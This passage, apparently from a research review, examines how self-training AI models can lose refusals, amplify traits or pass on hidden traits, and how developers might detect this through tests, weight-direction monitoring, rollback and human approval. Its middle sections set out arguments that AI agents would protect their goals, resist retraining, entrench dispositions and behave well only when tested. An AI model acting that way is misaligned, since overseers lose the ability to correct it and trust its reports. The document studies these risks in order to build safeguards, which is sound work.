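Subliminal learning depends heavily on the training set-up. Nief and colleagues trained students on the wolf-loving teacher's numbers with LoRA adapters of different ranks:

| Adapter rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 22.0% | 10.3% |

The best adapter rank differed between traits (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), and a liking for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. In these experiments, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter. It also weakened when they changed the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message, between training and testing. Students trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in at most 19.9% of answers when tested with a ChatGPT prompt, and at most 13.1% with an empty one.

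*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. It found none when training used plain gradient steps instead of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), small changes to the data, such as shuffling the numbers in the teacher's responses or paraphrasing its text, can also remove the signal.

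*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) conflicts with several of these findings. It reports transfer without adapters or adaptive optimizers, and even between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Its experiments used base models, while the earlier ones mostly used chat models, which may partly explain the conflict. If the result holds up, shared starting weights make subliminal learning easier to explain but are not necessary for it.

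SEAL trains adapters of rank 32, the rank at which the preference for wolves transferred best. But the best rank varies so much between traits that this match doesn't predict whether SEAL's text would transmit a trait.

### Narrow training, broad change

In emergent misalignment, the training data contains only one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on questions unrelated to code. According to Nief and colleagues, later work found the effect across several model families, sizes and training set-ups. They also describe models fine-tuned on outdated bird names that sometimes adopted the persona of someone from an earlier century.

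The change is broad but uneven, since some questions draw much worse answers than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so part of this pattern was already present. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity on training prompts and test questions in similar directions, which suggests that the model learns something more general than the narrow task. The researchers tried several learning schedules for one such task, but none both taught it equally well and left the model much better behaved.

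For this to happen with self-written data, the model would have to produce a lot of flawed text in some area without anyone filtering it out. That might happen in Absolute Zero, because its software doesn't check whether the code in the exercises is secure. If insecure programs made better exercises, the model could write and train on more of them. This remains a hypothesis, because the emergent misalignment experiments used bad examples that researchers had chosen deliberately.

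### Refusals during self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after they trained themselves, and coined the term "misevolution" for unintended harmful changes. Their largest set of results comes from four published Absolute Zero models. The first three columns of the table show the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a judge model rated safe on three benchmarks, and the last shows the percentage of malware requests that the model refused.

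| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 results got worse. A 4.5-point drop on HarmBench could be noise because it has only 400 requests, but noise can't explain a 6-point drop on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000. In a separate run of 200 training steps, Shao and colleagues measured safety every ten steps and found a gradual decline.

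Absolute Zero rewards the model for writing and working with programs, and never for declining, so the model may have learned to treat every request as an exercise. That could explain why it almost stopped refusing to write malware. The starting models were also not chat assistants with extensive safety training, as their modest initial scores suggest, so these results don't show how much safety a model with that training would lose.

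*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, which initially refused 96 to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of training with either Absolute Zero or another self-training method, EVOL-RL, they refused about 70 to 75%. Most of the drop in refusals came in the first 200 steps.

Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in SEAgent, an agent that learns to operate a computer by practising tasks that become harder as it improves. After training, it completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of 140 risky tasks, up from 39.5%. A more skilled agent will complete more tasks of every kind, including harmful ones, so this measure partly reflects ability. But the agent also seems to have become more willing to carry out harmful tasks. It followed some harmful instructions that it had explicitly refused before training, and it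 lost its earlier caution about phishing websites. Unsafe completions did fall from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, though each category had only about 14 tasks on average.

### Is self-written data the cause?

These declines don't show that self-written data is worse than other data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on ordinary datasets of mathematics problems, sentiment labels or code also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. It treats this loss of safety as a form of forgetting. To isolate the effect of self-written data, researchers would have to train the same model for the same number of steps on human-written exercises and compare the results.

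Self-training also doesn't always weaken refusals by a measurable amount, as the inconclusive safety tests by Xu and colleagues showed. Where it does, some of the damage may be easy to repair. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute Zero model brief safety training, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%. They call this a partial recovery because the original score was 64.0%, but the remaining gap is five answers out of 400, well within measurement error. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), harmless training in reasoning had made a model less safe. Including as few as 50 safety examples in the training reduced its compliance with harmful requests to a low level without hurting its reasoning. However, about 37% of the model's safe responses still contained the kind of reasoning that had previously led it to comply.

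### Which way does a loop push?

When a model trains on an unselected sample of its own text, the expected change in its weights is zero at every step, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. Each possible answer also keeps the same expected probability, apart from a small error that depends on the step size. Existing traits, good or bad, therefore tend to persist.

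Chance alone can change a model's dispositions. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of a model's samples, and in every round the model trains on 50 of them and reproduces their mix exactly. The standard error of the share is about 4 percentage points, so the trait could easily appear in 6% or 14% of samples after one round. If the loop runs long enough, the trait will disappear nine times in ten, and one time in ten it will appear in every sample. The average across many runs is still 10%, but each model has lost its variety. Larger samples slow this process. Huang and colleagues similarly prove that, under certain conditions, the randomness of sampling lowers the expected diversity of a model's answers.

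Sampling training text at a low temperature can also change a model's dispositions, because common behaviour then appears more often in the training data than in the model's normal output. Each round of training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which could make a mostly honest model more honest or a mostly sycophantic one more sycophantic.

Selection by a reward gives the loop a direction. Let p be the share of samples with a trait, and suppose the filter keeps those samples k times as often as the others. Their share of the training data is then

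p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If a trait appears in 10% of samples, and samples with the trait are twice as likely to be selected (k = 2), it makes up 0.2/1.1, or about 18%, of the training data. If the model reproduces that mix each time, the share rises to about 31% after two rounds, 47% after three and 64% after four. Each round doubles the odds of the trait, p/(1 − p), where p is its share of the samples.

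A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. If samples with the trait earn the task reward 80% of the time and other samples 40% of the time, k, the ratio of the two rates, is 2. For example, if self-edits that state guesses as facts led to higher quiz scores than careful ones, SEAL's outer loop would favour overconfident writing. Weak preferences also add up over many rounds. With k at 1.05, a trait found in 10% of samples reaches 56% after 50 rounds.

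Filtering can also remove a bad trait in the same way. If the filter keeps samples with the trait half as often as the others, the trait's share of the samples falls from 10% to 5.3% after one round and 2.7% after two. Dishonest or careless reasoning might well lead to wrong answers more often, and if so, rewarding correct answers would select against it. The agents that Chen and colleagues used to reduce sycophancy did this kind of selection deliberately, mostly training the small model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

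In theory, a trait unrelated to the reward should not change. Huang and colleagues show that an ideal update multiplies the probability of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Real updates use limited samples and approximate steps, so the relative probabilities of correct answers can drift. Huang and colleagues argue that the accumulated noise tends to make those answers less varied.

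### Models that copy their own traits

The broadest test of these ideas gives mostly reassuring results. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) gave models one of seven traits, then repeatedly trained models on text from the previous version. The traits included sycophancy, superstitious optimism, a mystical "bliss" and misalignment (for example, advising a user to put an entire bonus into a single technology start-up). GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first model given the trait.

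With ordinary fine-tuning, the traits usually persisted or faded. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each cycle had 250 or 1,000 examples, and in another experiment it persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing. In a version where the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait.

The exceptions were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples of it, but almost disappeared when it had trained on 26. The growth did not recur in any of ten repeats with new random seeds, though sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats. Amplification also tended to ruin the model. One model with a near-maximum score for optimism mostly wrote strings of lucky emojis, which a developer would notice.

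Preference training, by contrast, amplified traits reliably across a wide range of settings. Roe and colleagues used DPO to make each model prefer the latest version's answers to those of the original model, and continued from the latest weights in each cycle. The text usually stayed coherent, although its sentences became shorter. Most of the amplification disappeared when the researchers returned to the original weights before each cycle.

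Fine-tuning trains the model to copy the previous version, so its dispositions usually don't become stronger than that version's. DPO trains it to move away from the original model in the direction the previous version had already moved, so each cycle adds to the change.

The reassuring results apply less directly to a model that keeps updating itself. In the fine-tuning experiments, each cycle normally restarted from the original weights, so only the text carried over. Those experiments also had no task reward that could favour a trait. Self-Rewarding Language Models are closer to the worrying case because they apply DPO to successive versions of a model. But each preference pair contrasts two answers from the same version, so the direction of change depends on which answers the model rates higher when it acts as judge.

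Roe and colleagues asked only 12 questions per trait and used small datasets. They also cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained on its own articles, so fine-tuning without preferences isn't always harmless.

### Self-edits remain untested

A brief search of preprints found no study that measured a model's dispositions before and after a loop of SEAL-style self-edits. Shao and colleagues come closest on safety, but they trained their models by rewarding them for solving exercises. Roe and colleagues measured a wider range of traits, but their models did not write text to improve at a task.

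A direct test would give three copies of one model the same passages. One copy would train on the self-edits with the highest reward, another on self-edits picked at random, and the third on text that people wrote, all with the same number of tokens and training steps. Researchers would measure refusals, sycophancy and honesty after every round, and test a copy that gets no further training just as often to estimate the noise. A difference between the first two copies would show the effect of selection, and a difference between the second and third would show the effect of training on the model's own text. The test should cover both the outer loop and accumulated inner-loop updates.

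## Could a model steer its learning on purpose, and what would catch it?

The changes in refusals and traits described so far could occur without the model intending them. A model with its own goals might also favour certain updates for their effect on those goals. Researchers developed the argument for this concern years before language models could influence their own training.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

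Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to protect its goals from modification. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent has goals and picks the actions that it expects to serve them best.
2. Some of its actions change how it will act later, including what it will pursue.
3. It judges those changes by the goals it has now.
4. A later version with the same goals will usually do more for them than a version with different ones.

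The agent therefore has reason to prefer updates that keep its goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them, after which it works against its original goal. An update that helps the agent learn faster will also help it achieve its goals from then on, so Omohundro expects such agents to seek updates but to choose them carefully.

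He allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the goal itself, or storing the goal might take so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting part of it. An agent might also give itself a desire to retaliate even when retaliating would hurt it, and let others know, so that they don't harm it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for some agents. One of their examples is a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can change its own goal, so that every result counts as perfect. Suppose it has one game left, wins 60% of its games now, and would win only 10% if it no longer cared about winning. Three kinds of agent would value the change differently:

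| Kind of agent | Predicts its later moves from | Judges the result by | Value of changing the goal | Value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | how it will play after the change | its present goal | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ignorant | how it plays now | its present goal | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hedonistic | either | the goal it will have then | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The realistic agent keeps its goal, while the hedonistic agent changes it. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its goal and changing it, so it might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself, even if it can make any change at any time.

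The same property makes a realistic agent hard to correct. If its designers gave it the wrong goal and try to replace that goal, the agent will resist. If they meant it to keep learning what to value, it may prefer to become an agent that has stopped learning.

The proof also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that make small mistakes. In the worst case, after t steps in which the agent could modify itself, it loses

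min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ) )

of the value it could still have achieved. Here ε is the largest mistake it makes in one choice, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. It reaches its maximum of 10 at step 67. The loss can grow this much because a distant loss counts for little when the agent makes its choice, so even a small mistake can let through an update that does great harm later.

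An agent that optimizes perfectly but is slightly wrong about its goal or its environment doesn't get steadily worse in this way. Tětek and colleagues derive worst cases rather than predictions, and their analysis doesn't include people who could correct the agent. But an agent that tries to preserve its goals could still lose them.

### Do language models fit the argument?

The argument applies to a language model only if the model has stable goals, some idea of what an update will do, and influence over the update.

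Self-edits give a model the influence it would need to steer its learning, as do the weight changes that Fan and colleagues' 27B model wrote for itself. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary reinforcement learning as self-modification, because the agent follows one fixed learning rule. With a self-edit, the model's output helps determine its next weights, which is closer to the choice to self-modify that they analyse.

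The evidence for stable goals is weaker. In experiments, models have sometimes acted to avoid having their values retrained. This shows that a model can behave as the argument predicts, but not how often it would without an experimenter arranging the situation. A model's goals may also be shallow and depend on context. It might defend a value in a conversation about ethics but ignore it while listing facts about a bridge. To steer its learning through self-edits, a model would have to pursue the same goal while writing training data as it does elsewhere.

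There is only indirect evidence on whether models can predict what an update will do. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether models can predict their own behavior, including how a change to a prompt will affect their answers. In one example, they added a short misleading statement to a simple mathematics problem, which changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked separately, both models predicted that their answer would stay the same.

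In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated that 92% of its solutions to a programming exercise would call certain built-in functions, but only one of five did.

Raw scores can overstate how good models are at this. If a change to the prompt alters the answer in only 5% of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the details of each case. By this measure, current models have some skill but make systematic mistakes, and stronger models aren't always better. Reinforcement learning improved the average skill of three open models.

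That training did not consistently make models better at predicting themselves than at predicting others. A trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama could, although one comparison, between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did show an advantage for self-prediction. Much of the skill may therefore come from general knowledge of how language models behave. This is mildly encouraging for developers, because a separate model may be able to predict an update's effects about as well as the model that proposed it.

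These experiments changed prompts rather than weights. Predicting the effect of a weight update is probably harder, since one update can alter the answer to any prompt. But a model could steer its learning without good self-knowledge. It could know from published research that training on flattering answers tends to make a model flatter users. It could also use trial and error, as the 27B model did with its own edits, but it would need tests that measure the disposition it was trying to steer. Fan and colleagues gave the 27B model only mathematics problems.

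### Would the reward prevent it?

Current self-training systems mostly reward accuracy on a task, so the outer loop would generally select against steering only when it lowers the score. Suppose a model uses two lines of a 20-line self-edit to reinforce a value it already holds. The self-edit will tend to score lower if those lines displace facts that the test covers, but the loop won't select against them if they leave the score unchanged.

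A small drop in performance could also go unnoticed, since SEAL's short tests would often miss the loss of one fact. The reward therefore makes steering unlikely to last if it hurts performance substantially, but gives little protection if it does little or no harm. The reward also doesn't create a motive to steer. A model trained only to write useful study material may never produce lines about its own values, which is probably the best reason to doubt that present systems steer themselves deliberately.

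### Entrenching a disposition or reshaping it

A model could use its influence to entrench a disposition (make it harder for later training to change) or to reshape it. The goal-preservation argument predicts entrenchment, so reshaping needs another explanation. The model might judge an update by the goals it would have afterwards, like the hedonistic chess program, or make small mistakes that add up. It might also aim to change a disposition it has. For example, a model that often flatters users but values honesty could write training data that makes it flatter them less.

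Reshaping changes what the model does, so testing the model before and after the update might reveal it. An entrenched model can behave exactly as before, and the change may show only when somebody tries to retrain it. Developers could check for entrenchment by giving the original and updated models the same brief corrective training and comparing how much each one changes. If the updated model changes much less, the update has made the disposition more resistant to training, whether or not the model intended that.

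Entrenchment would sometimes make a model safer. The Absolute Zero models refused fewer harmful requests after training on their own exercises, and would have been safer if their refusals had been harder to change. The result for realistic agents can be read the same way, because an agent with the right goals is safer if it keeps them.

The disagreement is about whether developers can tell if a model's values are good. If they can't, a model that protects its values will also protect any mistakes in them. For now, it seems safer for developers to preserve good behaviour through their own training and tests than to rely on the model to do it, because that lets them change their minds later.

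### Reading the data and testing the model

A damaging update should be rejected whether or not the model intended the damage, and most of the available checks are the same in either case.

People, or another model, can read a self-edit before anyone trains on it. This review would catch an open attempt at steering, such as a line about resisting correction in a list of facts about a bridge. It would miss a trait carried by text that looks unrelated to it, as in subliminal learning, and it offers little help with generated adapters, which nobody can read. Direct weight edits are easier to inspect than adapters. Fan and colleagues point out that each edit is code that names the tensors it changes, so people can read it, compare it with others and undo it. But a reviewer who reads that an edit adds 0.5 to a bias in 48 layers still doesn't know how the model will respond to a harmful request.

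Before accepting an update, developers can run behavioural tests on the updated model itself to check whether it still refuses harmful requests, admits uncertainty and resists flattery. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the check before submission measured only accuracy on mathematics problems, so an edit that made the model less honest could have passed.

Even a perfect test result leaves some risk. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

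(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A model that has no failures in 1,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.3%. At a million similar requests a day, that would be up to 3,000 failures. To bring that upper limit down to 0.01%, developers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and would have to repeat them for each new update they want to accept.

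The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of ten requests provide much less information than a thousand different requests. If a disposition appears only in situations the tests don't cover, running more of the same tests won't reveal it. A model that recognizes a test could also behave well only while being tested.

Developers could also ask the model what its update is likely to do. In preliminary studies, Zeng and colleagues found that models' self-reports can suggest useful things to investigate, but the benefits were small. They warn that an unreliable report can be worse than none.

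### Comparing the weight change with known traits

A further check looks at the weights, and so doesn't depend on finding a prompt that triggers bad behaviour. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes how to find a direction in the weights that corresponds to a trait. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show the trait and another to show its opposite. If the two copies end up with weights θ₊ and θ₋, the direction is

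v = θ₊ − θ₋

They can then add v to a model's weights to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken the trait. In their experiments, this reduced sycophancy. It also partly restored refusals that a model had lost during fine-tuning, while preserving what the model had learned about the task.

To monitor an update Δ, developers can measure how closely it points in the same direction:

cos(Δ, v) = (Δ · v) / (‖Δ‖ ‖v‖)

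A value near 1 means the update changes the weights in almost the same way as training for the trait, and a value near 0 means the two changes are unrelated. The researchers report preliminary evidence that an "evil" direction can identify updates that cause emergent misalignment. They suggest such monitoring might detect rare behaviour that never appears in training or tests.

An update can have a low cosine with v and still move the model towards the trait. Suppose an update moves the weights 1 unit along v and 10 units at right angles to it, because most of the training was about something else. Its cosine is 1/√101, or about 0.1. An update that moved the weights 1 unit along v and nowhere else would have a cosine of 1, but would move them no further towards the trait. Developers should therefore also measure the distance moved along v, and add it up over successive updates. They would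 need to measure many harmless updates as well, to learn which values are normal.

Monitoring also misses any trait for which nobody has made a direction, and a model may be able to acquire a known trait through a different change in its weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a related problem. The researchers changed a model's behaviour by editing a direction in its weights, then fine-tuned the edited model. In some runs, much of the old behaviour came back, even though fine-tuning restored only 0.4% of the direction's original strength on average, and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along that direction as along random ones, but almost none of that change undid the edit.

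A monitor that checked only whether the edit had been reversed would have found almost nothing while the behaviour returned. The experiment also suggests that behaviour may be hard to entrench by editing weights, since an edit can remain nearly intact and still fail to protect the behaviour it was meant to produce.

### Rollback and a person's approval

Developers who kept the earlier weights can restore them if a problem appears after an update is deployed. Rollback is quick for a single adapter, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Rollback also can't undo what the model has already done, and text the model wrote may now be in another model's training data.

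Rollback is harder when updates build on each other. Suppose the fortieth of 100 updates made a model less honest. Going back to version 39 also discards the 60 later updates, including any useful ones. Subtracting only the fortieth update keeps the later ones, but the model may have written their training data while it was less honest, so some of the effect could remain. If the model became less honest gradually, there may be no clear version to return to.

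Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every new version a model makes of itself, for safety as well as task performance, and that a person approve it before anyone uses it. They don't report an experiment on how well such approval works. The main advantage of requiring approval is that the model in use stays the same until someone accepts responsibility for replacing it.

The reviewer still depends on the other checks, because nobody can judge billions of weights by looking at them. The model's explanation of its update is a poor substitute for those checks. In Ling and colleagues' experiments, the small model's explanations rarely matched its edits, even though it had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. The reviewer needs test results that the model did not produce or select.

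The model must also be unable to alter those results. Fan and colleagues hid the reserved practice problems from their model, but in the repair experiment they did not block access to files containing the undamaged weights. They checked the model's code and found that it had never opened those files. Omohundro expects a capable enough system to treat any barrier as a problem to solve, so developers would need to record the model's actions as well as restrict them.

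Approval also takes time. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 750 copies from one round of SEAL's outer loop would need more than 62 hours, about ten times as long as the round itself. A reviewer would probably approve only the final model. They would then never see most of the self-edits the loop had rewarded, so software would have to save them and flag the ones that deserve a closer look.
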